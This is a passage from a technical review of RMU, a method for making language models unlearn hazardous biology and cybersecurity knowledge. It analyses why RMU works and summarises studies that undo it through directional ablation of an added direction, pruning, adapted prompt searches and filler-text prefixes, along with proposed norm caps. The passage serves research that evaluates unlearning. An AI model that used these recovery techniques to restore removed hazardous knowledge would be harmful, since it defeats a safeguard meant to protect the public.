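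When two tokens have activations of norm 3 that are perpendicular to each other and to u, the changes needed to turn them into c·u have a cosine similarity of 0.82. The similarity falls to 0.10 for activations of norm 20, so a change that helps with one token helps very little with the other. Adding c·u, which has norm 6.5, to an activation of norm 20 wouldn't do much harm, because the sum would still have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original activation.

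Dang and colleagues approach the question through noise sensitivity. They add the same noise vector ξ to an activation h and measure how much the output of the following layers changes, relative to its original size:

noise sensitivity = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

The paper uses the average activation over the forget set as h. In the base versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the sensitivity fell with depth. A small disturbance is therefore enough to scramble an early layer's output, while a later layer needs a larger disturbance and hence a larger c. (The paper also has "larger c" for early layers, which looks like a slip.) The growing norms may partly explain the fall in sensitivity, since noise of a fixed length is a smaller fraction of a longer vector.

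After RMU, Zephyr-7B's sensitivity to the noise was lowest at layer 8, directly after the point where the noise was added. This is expected given normalisation, because the activations at layer 7 are longer after RMU, so the same noise changes their direction less.

Dang and colleagues also try to derive the best c from this measure. They replace the later layers by a linear map J and look for the c that makes the difference between the outputs for c·u + ε and for the original activation as small as possible. The answer is:

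c = (‖J(h − ε)‖ / ‖J·u‖) × cos(J·u, J(h − ε))

The paper uses this derivation to explain why a larger c goes with closer alignment between the activations and u. The derivation is hard to accept as an account of unlearning because, if h is the original activation, as the paper states, the formula gives the c that disturbs the later layers least. In practice, c comes from a search over settings, not from this formula.

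Dang and colleagues recommend an early target layer because deeper layers need a larger c, which makes the model more easily disrupted by stray forget-set words.

### A target that grows with the activations

If RMU fails because the target is shorter than the activations, the obvious repair is to make its length depend on them. Dang and colleagues call this Adaptive RMU. It replaces the fixed c in the forget term by a multiple β of the base model's activation norm on the same text:

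adaptive forget term = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − β·‖h₀(t)‖·u‖²

The retain term stays the same. The reported results use β = 5, though 2, 3 and 10 were also tried. By the earlier derivation, adding a perpendicular vector five times as long as the content cuts the content's share to 1/√26, or about 0.20, whatever the content's length. The training task also stays easy in principle, because the changes required for two perpendicular activations of equal norm point in nearly the same direction at every depth, with a cosine of 0.96.

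Adaptive RMU needs no more computation per training run than RMU. It also shortens the search for good settings, because one value of β can work for all layers, whereas RMU needs a separate search for c at each layer. Dang and colleagues concede that choosing β still takes trial and error.

At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy to 23.7% in biology and 26.5% in cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% in both for RMU in the same experiments. Random guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would typically score within 1.2 points of 25%, so 23.7% is indistinguishable from guessing and 28.8% is slightly better. The lower biology score came with lower general accuracy, as Adaptive RMU scored 55.0% on MMLU and RMU scored 56.8%.

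The difference was larger when Dang and colleagues averaged over target layers. They report that biology accuracy was 13.1% lower with Adaptive RMU than with RMU for layers 3 to 10, and 15.6% lower for layers 11 to 31. They conclude that Adaptive RMU works with most layers, but their results on other models are much less consistent. The table gives biology accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy, in percent, for some of the target layers.

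| Model | Base model | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8 / 60.0 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 53.2 / 59.7 | 64.8 / 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 / 62.0 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 56.7 / 61.5 | 70.4 / 62.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 / 58.7 | 26.3 / 55.7 | 24.5 / 47.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 | 27.4 / 56.7 | 61.1 / 58.2 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

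Applying RMU at layer 7 works well in all three models, but the outcome can change completely from one layer to the next, as it does in Yi-6B between layers 7 and 8. At layer 11, Mistral-7B's biology score collapses, and the model also loses more than 23 points on MMLU. At layer 31, RMU has almost no effect.

A vector five times as long as the content would overwhelm it at any depth, so the failures at late layers suggest that training never got the activations near the target. Perhaps 500 small updates to three layers can't move them that far, since an activation of norm 50 would have to move a distance of about 255. Scaling can make the target long enough, but it doesn't solve every problem with late layers.

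The choice of texts can make RMU fail at any layer. When Dang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with the biology and cybersecurity retain sets, Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy stayed above 60% for nearly all target layers. It fell below 30% only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. They found that the biology forget and retain sets overlap by 20.8% in single words and 5.5% in pairs of words, and the cybersecurity sets by 27.5% and 12.3%. The two terms of the loss conflict if training has to change the activations for a word in the forget set and preserve them for the same word in the retain set.

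Using Adaptive RMU to unlearn economics, law and physics also lowered accuracy on other subjects. With layer 7 as the target, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell to about chance on all three, but its accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects dropped from 58.9% to 39.4%.

### Do memorised facts need a later layer?

Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, instead favour later layers. They entered Adaptive RMU in a competition to make models forget memorised documents, including invented biographies with telephone numbers and addresses. They tried every set of three consecutive layers in the 16-layer OLMo-1B and got the best overall score from layers 12 to 14. For the 32-layer OLMo-7B, they recommend layers 24 to 26. They suggest that early layers are suited to removing hazardous knowledge, which depends on context, and later layers to removing isolated facts.

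The scores only partly support this. The overall score averages three things: how well the model forgets some documents and keeps others, its MMLU accuracy, and how hard it is to tell from the model's loss whether a document was in its training data. Layers 12 to 14 had the best overall score because they did much better on the third measure, scoring 0.835 compared with 0.357 for layers 5 to 7. Layers 5 to 7 did better on forgetting and keeping documents, scoring 0.637 compared with 0.565. The MMLU accuracies were almost identical and close to chance. The best layers to change therefore depend on the goal of unlearning, and this experiment doesn't show that late layers are better at making a model stop answering.

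*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses both Adaptive RMU and the original RMU as baselines.

### Why prompt search looked powerless

The same theory may explain RMU's apparent resistance to jailbreaks. Li and colleagues reported that an automated search for jailbreak text failed against an unlearned model. Such searches use the gradient, which estimates how much the model's loss would change if one token of the prompt were slightly different. Without a useful gradient, the search can't identify promising changes.

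Dang and colleagues argue that RMU removes this information. A change to the prompt can affect the output only through the target layer, so by the chain rule the gradient is the product of how much the output changes with the activation and how much the activation changes with the prompt. If training has brought the activation to c·u for every hazardous prompt, small changes to the prompt barely move it. The second factor is then close to zero, and so is the gradient.

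The argument also assumes that ε is negligible, and Dang and colleagues did not measure the gradients. They cite the failed search by Li and colleagues as implicit confirmation. But even a gradient of exactly zero describes only the immediate surroundings of a prompt. A step function, for example, has zero slope almost everywhere, including right beside the step. A search may therefore fail because it had no gradient to follow, even if a successful prompt exists and the model still has the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues showed that such a failure can be misleading when they adapted a search to RMU and raised the unlearned Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

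## Do the answers return when the added direction is removed or the norm is limited?

RMU puts a large vector into the activations on hazardous text. Anyone who can edit the activations can remove that vector and see whether the right answers return. The answers should return if RMU added the vector to the activations' original contents, but not if the vector replaced them.

### Addition or replacement

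Write h₀ for the base model's activation on a hazardous token at the target layer, and h for the unlearned model's. The two hypotheses are:

addition: h = h₀ + v

replacement: h = c·u + ε

Here v is roughly the same vector for every hazardous token, and ε is a small remainder that holds little information about the text.

RMU's loss asks for replacement, because the forget term is zero only when every hazardous activation equals c·u. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, divide the forget term into two parts:

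forget term = ‖m − c·u‖² + average of ‖h(t) − m‖²

where m is the mean activation over the forget set. The first part measures how far the mean is from the target. The second measures how widely the activations spread around their mean. If both parts fell to zero, the later layers would receive the same vector for every hazardous text. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate this with a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and mother a game developer. After complete replacement, the model would have to answer questions about the two parents alike.

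Adding one vector to all the activations shifts their mean but not their spread, so it can reduce only the part of the loss that comes from the mean's distance to the target. That part may be most of the loss. In the previous section's illustration, the content has norm 3 and is perpendicular to u, and c is 6.5. The squared distance from the target is 3² + 6.5² = 51.25 before training. Adding 6.5·u cuts it to 3² = 9, a reduction of 82%, and leaves all the content in place. To remove the other 18%, training would have to cancel the content token by token.

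Layers can only add to the residual stream, so moving every token's activation to RMU's fixed target requires adding a different vector for each token. RMU trains only three MLPs, for a few hundred short updates, so the model may well learn mostly to add a shared vector.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a related method that explicitly aims to add a direction to the model's original activation, h₀. Its training target on the forget set is h₀ + c·w, where w is a direction that represents a concept, while RMU's target is c·u alone. A model that matched the h₀ + c·w target exactly would still contain its whole original activation, which a model that matched RMU's target exactly would lose.

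The cosines with u that Dang and colleagues measured don't distinguish the two hypotheses, because a long added vector gives a cosine near 1 even if all the content is still there.

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, invented facts about people, used RMU to unlearn some of them, and read the model's provisional answers from its middle layers. A trace of the unlearned facts remained, weaker than before unlearning but stronger than in a model that had never seen them. However, some of that trace could come from layers before the retrained ones, so it is weak evidence about what happens at the target layer.

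### What removing the vector would do in each case

To remove the added vector, you first have to estimate it. The usual estimate is the difference in means. Run the same hazardous prompts through both models, average the activations of each, and subtract:

r = average of h − average of h₀

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The unit vector r̂ is the added direction. Directional ablation then removes everything that an activation contains along it:

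h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

The product h·r̂ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) is the length of h along r̂.

In a hypothetical example, a model has three-dimensional activations and is given two hazardous questions. The base model's activation is (3, 0, 0) on one question and (0, 3, 0) on the other. The direction u is (0, 0, 1) and c is 6.5.

If unlearning adds a vector to the activations, they become (3, 0, 6.5) and (0, 3, 6.5). The difference in means is (0, 0, 6.5), so r̂ equals u, and ablating r̂ restores the original activations, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), exactly.

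Under replacement, both activations are (0, 0, 6.5). The base model's mean activation is (1.5, 1.5, 0), so r is (−1.5, −1.5, 6.5), and ablating r turns both activations into about (1.36, 1.36, 0.63). This vector gives the later layers no information about which question the user asked, because it is the same for both, even though its cosine similarity with the base model's mean is 0.95.

Fluent text and normal-looking activations could therefore return even if RMU had replaced the content. An average activation for hazardous biology might well be enough to produce a fluent paragraph about biology. Correct answers to many different questions are much better evidence that the content survived, because ablation applies the same operation to every question and can't add the information specific to each one.

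RMU could also do something in between, such as adding the vector and weakening the original content. If training shrank the content evenly to 40% of its length, ablation would remove the added vector, and normalisation at the next sublayer would then stretch the content back to full length. Ablation would fail only if training erased the content almost entirely, or distorted it in a way that differs from question to question.

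### One direction for each subject

Arditi and Chughtai ran this test on the released Zephyr-7B in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They took the difference in means at the last token of hazardous prompts, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. They then removed both directions together from the model's intermediate activations. (An equivalent approach is to edit the weights so that no layer can write along those directions.)

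The model's answers became fluent again, and its activations moved closer to the base model's. The text still often differed from the base model's. To measure how much knowledge had come back, Arditi and Chughtai used the WMDP questions and computed the share of the gap recovered:

share = (accuracy after ablation − unlearned accuracy) / (base accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

Ablation recovered about 71% of the gap in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published, this corresponds to a rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

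The recovery of 71% of the accuracy gap in biology shows that the activations still depended on the question. Otherwise, accuracy would have stayed close to chance, however fluent the text became. But 29% of the gap in biology and more than half of the gap in cybersecurity remained, which Arditi and Chughtai took as a sign of deeper unlearning in addition to the shallow kind.

They suggest that the deeper part comes from neurons that RMU has repurposed, changing what they write but not when they fire. A neuron that fires on hazardous text presumably used to write something helpful there. Suppose it used to write (1, 0, 0) and now writes (0, 0, 1), the direction of u. Ablation removes the (0, 0, 1) but doesn't restore the (1, 0, 0). This would be replacement on a small scale, limited to the contributions of three MLPs. Their preliminary attempts to check this explanation directly were inconclusive.

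### A separate direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues repeated the test on the same model but estimated a separate direction for every layer. They had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the forget set documents, ran these through both models, and took the difference between the models' mean outputs at each layer. They then removed each layer's direction from that layer's output while the unlearned model answered the WMDP questions.

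Ablation raised biology accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, recovering 101% of the gap to the base model's 64.4%. The 0.3-point excess is well within chance variation. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering 93% of the gap to the base model's 42.6%. The MMLU score barely changed, from 57.1% to 57.3%.

(A share is less reliable in cybersecurity, because the gap is only 14.9 points. One point of accuracy is worth almost 7% of the gap there and about 3% in biology.)

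The same procedure restored less accuracy in models that Łucki and colleagues had trained in other ways. With NPO, biology accuracy rose from 29.5% to 45.1%, closing 45% of the gap, and MMLU accuracy fell by 6.5 points. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety training method that they used to make the model refuse, biology accuracy rose from 27.9% to 50.7%, closing 62% of the gap, and MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points. Ablation works particularly well on RMU, as you would expect if RMU works by adding a vector.

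Łucki and colleagues also tried removing directions at only some layers. Removing them at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU retrains, recovered all of the lost accuracy. Removing them at layer 7 alone raised biology accuracy to 56.7%, recovering 78% of the loss.

The result for layer 7 alone is the cleaner test of addition against replacement. When ablation starts at layer 5, it also changes what layers 6 and 7 receive, and might stop them from overwriting content that they otherwise would have overwritten. When ablation acts only on the output of layer 7, RMU has already done all that it does. If the later layers can still get 56.7% of the questions right, then most of the content that they need had survived next to the added vector. (They can also use the activations of tokens before the first hazardous word, which RMU hardly changes, so not all of the credit belongs to the content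 beside the vector.)

The remaining 22% of the gap comes back only when ablation covers layers 5 and 6 too. This fits badly with the idea that the neurons were put to another use. If their old contributions had been essential to the answers, ablation at layers 5 to 7 couldn't have brought back full accuracy, because it restores at most the average of what the neurons used to write, as in the replacement example above.

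Pruning also restored much of the lost accuracy. Łucki and colleagues scored each weight of the unlearned model for its importance on the forget set and on MMLU questions. They then set to zero the weights that mattered only on the forget set, about 0.9% of the total. This removed both those weights' part of the added vector and their original contribution to the activations. Biology accuracy still rose to 54.0%, closing 70% of the gap with the base model, and cybersecurity accuracy rose to 41.8%, closing 95%, so the model could answer most of the lost questions without the original contribution of those weights.

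### A replication with controls

In 2026, a researcher repeated the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an informal project that covered six models, each with biology unlearned by a different method. The researcher tried three ways to bring the answers back. The first was to ablate the added direction, estimated as the difference between the base and unlearned models' mean activations on forget-set prompts. The second was to ablate the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the third was to train the model further on school mathematics problems.

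Removing the added direction raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, closing 57% of the gap to the base model's 73.2%. A model trained with a variant of RMU rose from 34.3% to 57.9%, closing 61% of its gap. General accuracy on MMLU stayed flat for both models. These are the best results for each model, so they slightly overstate recovery.

The earlier studies did not control for the possibility that removing almost any direction raises the score of a model close to guessing. The replication compared the added direction with a matched control direction and several random ones, and removing any of these produced no significant recovery. The random directions are a weak control, and less convincing than the matched one, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions usually captures only about 1/64 of a given vector's length. Removing it subtracts a component of length about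 0.1 from a vector of norm 6.5, which leaves the activation practically unchanged.

At least in the variant, the vector that blocks the answers is separate from the mechanism for refusing. Removing the variant's refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but biology accuracy didn't change, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. This helps rule out the possibility that RMU strengthened an ordinary refusal and that ablation worked merely by making the model willing to answer. The test was inconclusive for the RMU model itself, because removing the best candidate for a refusal direction only partly reduced refusals.

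The table shows the results of directional ablation. Accuracies are percentages, and each share is calculated from the accuracies in its own row. The 54.2% for removing one direction at all layers of Zephyr-7B is Łucki and colleagues' figure for Arditi and Chughtai's approach.

| Model and subject | Directions removed | Unlearned | After ablation | Base | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
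| Zephyr-7B, biology | One direction at all layers | 29.9 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 70% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | Layer 7 only | 29.9 | 56.7 | 64.4 | 78% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | Separate direction for each layer | 29.9 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 101% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | Separate direction for each layer | 27.7 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | One direction | 28.0 | 53.9 | 73.2 | 57% |

None of these experiments covered Yi-34B or Mixtral-8x7B, for which Li and colleagues set c to 300 instead of 6.5.

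### Why one direction recovers less than several

The simplest reason is that three layers contribute to the change. Layers 5 and 6 shift the activations much less than layer 7, but layer 6 works from an input that layer 5 has already disturbed, and layer 7 from one that both have disturbed. Part of what layers 6 and 7 add is therefore wrong in a way that depends on the question. No single direction describes these errors, and ablation after layer 7 is too late to prevent them. Ablation at layer 5 removes the disturbance before it reaches layer 6.

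Ablating one direction may not fully remove the added vectors, even when they have a simple structure. Suppose they all lie in a plane with perpendicular axes p and q. One token receives 7p, and another receives 5p + 3q. The difference in means finds the direction of their mean, 6p + 1.5q. Ablating it leaves each token with a stray vector of norm 1.7. If the content of each token has norm 3, its share of the total norm rises from 0.39 for the first token and 0.46 for the second to 0.87 for both. This restores most of the content's share, but removing the remaining stray vectors requires ablating a second direction.

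The difference between the two models probably also changes direction with depth, because later layers transform whatever passes through them. A direction measured at one layer would then miss the difference at another. This can be only a secondary reason, because ablation at layers 5 to 7 alone recovers everything, and later layers can't transform an added vector that never gets past layer 7.

The studies may differ partly because of how they measured the direction. Arditi and Chughtai used only the last token of each prompt, although the tokens in a multiple-choice question differ widely. Łucki and colleagues used more of the prompt but had to discard outliers first. In Zephyr-7B, the beginning-of-text marker and the first line breaks have activations so far from all others that they bias the difference in means.

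Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both models, 25.9 points for Llama-3-8B and 24.3 for Zephyr-7B. Llama-3-8B recovered a smaller share of its lost accuracy (57%, compared with 70% for Zephyr-7B) because unlearning had lowered its accuracy more. It isn't clear whether a separate direction for each layer would have closed the gap for Llama-3-8B as well.

### Estimating the direction without the base model

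Computing the difference in means requires the base model. Someone with only the unlearned model can instead compare its activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. Łucki and colleagues did this for every layer, using either Wikitext or MMLU questions as the harmless text.

| Subject | Harmless text | WMDP after ablation | Share of the gap | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
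| Biology | Wikitext | 52.5 | 66% | 52.4 |
| Biology | MMLU questions | 54.6 | 72% | 53.7 |
| Cybersecurity | Wikitext | 37.3 | 64% | 54.6 |
| Cybersecurity | MMLU questions | 39.3 | 78% | 54.7 |

These estimates recover about as much as a single direction estimated with the base model. They also lower the MMLU score by 2.4 to 4.7 points from the unlearned model's 57.1%.

This side effect makes sense because ablation removes some useful information together with the added vector. The estimated direction mixes three differences between a hazardous biology question and an encyclopedia article: the question triggers RMU's added vector, it is about biology, and it is written as an exam question. The base model's activations also reflect the last two differences, and the model needs that information. MMLU questions have the same format as WMDP questions, so using them for the comparison removes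 the difference in format, and they gave slightly better results on both measures.

If the estimated direction is off by an angle θ, removing it also leaves part of the added vector behind, with a norm of 6.5 × sin θ in the running example. An error of 10 degrees leaves a norm of 1.1, and the content makes up 94% of the total norm. An error of 30 degrees leaves 3.25, and the content's share falls to 68%. The leftover is proportional to the length of the added vector, so a model with a much larger c should require a more precise estimate, unless its ordinary activations are proportionally longer.

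A poor estimate of the added direction can make recovery depend on the prompt format. Łucki and colleagues pooled both models' activations on hazardous questions and removed the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled activations varied most. Biology accuracy reached 53.7% with the chat format around each question, but only 34.1% without it. Removing the difference in means instead, with a separate direction for each layer, recovered nearly the whole gap in both formats.

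### What limiting the norm should do

Limiting the length of the activations, without removing the added direction, might also undo RMU. If the added vector obscures the content because it is so large, capping the norm might make the content usable again. There seems to be no published test of this on an RMU model, so what follows is a prediction based on how normalisation works.

The closest published experiment tests the reverse, whether limiting parts of the activations can cause unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any one time. It then clamps chosen features, which means forcing them to a set value. On Gemma-2-2B, two versions of this method lowered biology accuracy from 58.6% to 29.9% and 27.2%,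 compared with 31.5% for RMU. Editing selected features can therefore change what a model answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether limiting a norm would bring answers back.

The obvious way to limit the norm is to rescale the whole activation to its original norm, but this leaves the ratio of the content to the added vector unchanged. For example, if the content has norm 3 and a perpendicular added vector has norm 6.5, the total norm is 7.16. Rescaling the total to 3 multiplies both parts by 0.42, so the content has norm 1.26 and the added vector 2.72.

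Limiting an activation's norm wouldn't affect the next sublayer, because RMSNorm discards length. *CWM* (2026) describes a technique for inserting information into a model's activations by adding a vector perpendicular to the existing one, because a change of direction survives RMSNorm.

Rescaling does affect later layers, because the next sublayer adds its output to a residual stream that is now less than half as long. If that output has norm 2, rescaling raises it from 28% to 67% of the stream's length. The model computed this output from a distorted input, so rescaling gives more weight to a mistake. It also shrinks the original content relative to what later layers add. Rescaling at layer 7 should therefore restore few answers or none, and may make the model's output worse.

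Rescaling at every layer would cause another problem. Activations grow longer with depth, so a single limit low enough to affect layer 7 would shrink activations in later layers far below their normal length.

A limit on the component along u should work much better. It leaves everything else in the activation untouched:

h′ = h − max(0, h·u − 1) u

This formula cuts the component along u to 1 if it is longer than 1, and otherwise changes nothing. In the example, the added vector shrinks from 6.5 to 1 while the content keeps its norm of 3, so the content's share of the total norm rises from 0.42 to 3/√10, or about 0.95. The content's contribution to an attention score would rise from 0.18 to about 0.90 of its normal size.

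A looser cap does less. With a limit of 2, the content's share is 0.83, and with a limit of 3 it is 0.71.

This kind of cap is a milder form of directional ablation, which would reduce the component to zero. It needs an estimate of the same direction, so errors in the estimate would affect it too. It might do less damage on harmless text, because it changes nothing while the component stays below the limit, whereas ablation removes the whole component, including anything useful the base model produced there. That could matter when the direction is estimated without the base model, since ablation then lowers the MMLU score by several points. With a good estimate, ablation hardly lowers the score, so a cap would have little to improve.

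All of this assumes that RMU adds a direction to the original content rather than replacing that content. If RMU had replaced it and left a remainder of norm 0.5, the same cap would raise the remainder's share from 0.08 to 0.45, but the later layers would only receive a much clearer copy of a remainder that doesn't contain the question.

Capping each entry of the activation separately doesn't require estimating the direction, but it probably wouldn't help either. RMU draws every entry of u from the same range, so the added vector is spread over all of them. With 4,096 entries and a norm of 6.5, the largest entries are about 0.18. Capping the added vector's entries at 0.1 would still leave it with a norm of about 5. A limit at that level would also remove some of the content, which occupies the same entries and typically has values of about 0.05.

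## Is the knowledge still in the later layers?

Directional ablation brings back most of the lost answers without changing any weights, so the unlearned model must still contain most of what it needs to produce them. Yet several studies searched the activations of RMU models for those answers and found almost nothing, and some concluded that RMU removes knowledge well.

These findings are compatible because RMU can remove an answer from the model's activations, where an observer could otherwise read it, without changing the weights that would compute the answer from the right input.

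RMU doesn't change the weights in layers 8 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, so those layers would give exactly the base model's answers if they received the base model's activations for every token. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, by Arditi and Chughtai, reports that RMU changes only the MLP output weights in layers 5 to 7. If so, it retrains three matrices with 14,336 × 4,096 entries each, or about 176 million of the model's 7.2 billion weights (2.4%). It is still unclear how much these weights contributed to the model's knowledge before RMU changed them.

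### Searching the activations for the answer

The probes that Li and colleagues trained were linear. For each of the letters A, B, C and D, a linear probe multiplies the entries of an activation by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights so that the highest score matches the right answer as often as possible. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing in both subjects and at both model sizes.

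Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens, which needs no training. It takes the activation after a middle layer, applies the model's output matrix to it, and treats the highest-scoring of the four answer letters as the model's provisional answer. In the base model, the best layer gave the right letter for 66.2% of the biology questions. In the RMU model, the best layer reached 31.8%, hardly more than the model's normal score of 29.9%. Picking the best of 32 layers also inflates the result a little, since each reading has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The cybersecurity results were similar, with 42.7% for the base model and 30.0% for the RMU model.

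The same method found much more knowledge in the model that Łucki and colleagues had trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. Its normal biology score was 27.9%, but the best layer scored 48.2% according to the paper's results table, or 56% according to its text. A model trained to refuse apparently still computes many of the answers without outputting them, while RMU models don't seem to compute many of them at all.

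Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared eight unlearning methods across three model families and reached a similar result for RMU with a wider range of prompts. They reworded the biology questions in several ways or put unrelated filler text in front of them, then checked the model's written answers, the logits of the four answer letters, and the output of probes at every layer. None of the prompts raised the RMU model's accuracy significantly, and the probes found no meaningful information. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust and as successfully removing the targeted knowledge.

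However, only 40% of the RMU model's answers were a single letter, as the question required, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues counted the rest as guesses with 25% accuracy. The overall accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, which understates how well the model did on the questions it answered in the required format, where it was noticeably better than chance.

Jang and colleagues see this as some support for the idea that unlearning suppresses knowledge only at the output. But they also found that the logits of the four letters were hardly more accurate than the written answers, which suggests that the model hadn't computed correct answers that it then failed to write. A simpler explanation is that RMU disturbs the activations less on some questions than on others. If a question contains only weak trigger words, the later layers may still work well enough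 to produce a single letter and to choose the right one more often. The questions that get correctly formatted answers may also be easier.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is gone

In the base model, the logit lens starts to find the right answers at layer 19, twelve layers after layer 7, which RMU targets. The layers in between have to compare the options with the question and bring in the relevant facts. In the unlearned model, they receive a distorted input and don't do this properly, so there is no answer for a probe or a logit lens to find at layer 19 or later.

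This can happen even when every later weight is intact. Suppose the input to a later layer is scaled to length 1, and one neuron there fires and produces answer A only when the first entry exceeds 0.8. Another neuron does the same for the second entry and answer B. The base model's activation (3, 0, 0) scales to (1, 0, 0), so the A neuron fires. The unlearned model's activation (3, 0, 6.5) scales to (0.42, 0, 0.91), so neither neuron fires. A probe placed after these neurons would find nothing, but removing the 6.5 would restore answer A.

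A probe at layer 7 probably couldn't work out the answer itself, even if the activation still contains the whole question alongside the added vector. The right letter depends on the order of the options, so a probe can predict it only if the model has already compared the options or the probe can do so itself. On Zephyr-7B, a linear probe that chooses among four letters has about 16,000 parameters, and half of the biology test gives it about 640 answer letters to learn from, which isn't enough to learn biology. The probe would therefore fail where an expert given the same question could answer it.

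The later layers already contain the biology knowledge, so they are a much better tool for reading the activation at layer 7. Directional ablation in effect uses them this way, by cleaning up the activation and then running the rest of the model on it. A model's ordinary output is also the logit-lens reading after its last layer. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, ablation raised the accuracy of that reading from about chance to the base model's level without changing the weights. So the near-chance reading before ablation can't have shown that the knowledge was gone.

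Jang and colleagues saw the same effect with another method, erasure of language memory (ELM). The ELM model scored about 30% on the ordinary biology questions. When unrelated filler text came first, its accuracy rose to as much as 57.3%, and the probes found the answers too. The filler contained no biology and did not change the weights. A failed probe is therefore evidence about one model on one kind of prompt, and a different prompt may give a different result.

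Probes recover knowledge well when unlearning has changed only the end of the computation. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* studies classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. After unlearning, linear probes on the hidden features recovered nearly the original accuracy, and adjusting only the final classification step could make a network appear to have forgotten a class. RMU instead disturbs an early step, so all the later layers appear to lack the knowledge.

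The failed probes make it unlikely that an RMU model computes the right answers and then suppresses them, as a refusing model seems to. They also suggest that someone who can read the activations but not change them would learn little from the later layers.

### A measure of what remains

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tried to measure how much knowledge remains after unlearning. They tested RMU, but on a very different kind of knowledge from WMDP. Their main results use TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model these facts by fine-tuning, then try to make it forget them.

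The measure concerns whether the activations reveal that a text belongs to the forget set. Goel and colleagues train one probe on the base model's last-layer activations and another on the unlearned model's. Both have to predict whether a text is in the forget set, and a penalty pushes them to make the same predictions. The measure is then:

residual knowledge = H(Y) − ½ × (loss of the base model's probe + loss of the unlearned model's probe)

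H(Y) is the uncertainty about a text's label before looking at any activations, which is 1 bit if half of the texts are in the forget set. If both probes identify the forget-set texts perfectly, their losses are zero and the residual knowledge is 1 bit. If the unlearned model's activations contain no information about the label, the probes can agree only if both guess, and the residual knowledge is zero. Unlearned knowledge is the information about the label in the base model's activations beyond the residual knowledge.

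These results are in bits, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
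| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

RMU left the least residual knowledge, with similar results for a Gemma model (0.07 bits) and a Qwen model (0.09 bits). A Llama model retrained without the forgotten authors had 0.002 bits, so even RMU left about 40 times as much knowledge as a model would have if it had never been trained on them.

The numbers seem rough, and their ranking is probably more reliable than their values. The paper defines unlearned and residual knowledge so that they add up to the base model's total information about the label. The base model is the same in every row, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89. The estimates are lower bounds, which may explain some of the difference.

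A low value is also hard to interpret for RMU. RMU is supposed to mark forget-set text with a large, distinctive vector, which should make the label easier to read from the activations. Perhaps RMU disturbed the activations for all the invented authors, including the ones it was meant to keep, because the texts about them are so alike. The two groups would then be hard to tell apart even if the model remembered both.

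The measure uses only the last layer, so it has the same weakness as the logit lens. If the middle layers receive a distorted input, the last layer may show little of what the weights contain. Goel and colleagues leave an audit of the weights to future work.

Across methods and model sizes, residual knowledge correlated with how well the answers could be recovered, at 0.45 to 0.56 for directional ablation, depending on the model family, and at 0.60 to 0.71 for brief fine-tuning. RMU on WMDP doesn't fit this pattern. RMU leaves less residual knowledge than NPO by this measure, but ablation restored much more of the lost accuracy in the RMU model than in the NPO model. The two results come from different sets of facts and different models, so they don't refute the correlation, but they are a reason not to read RMU's 0.08 bits of residual knowledge as a sign of safety.

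### What pruning shows about the weights

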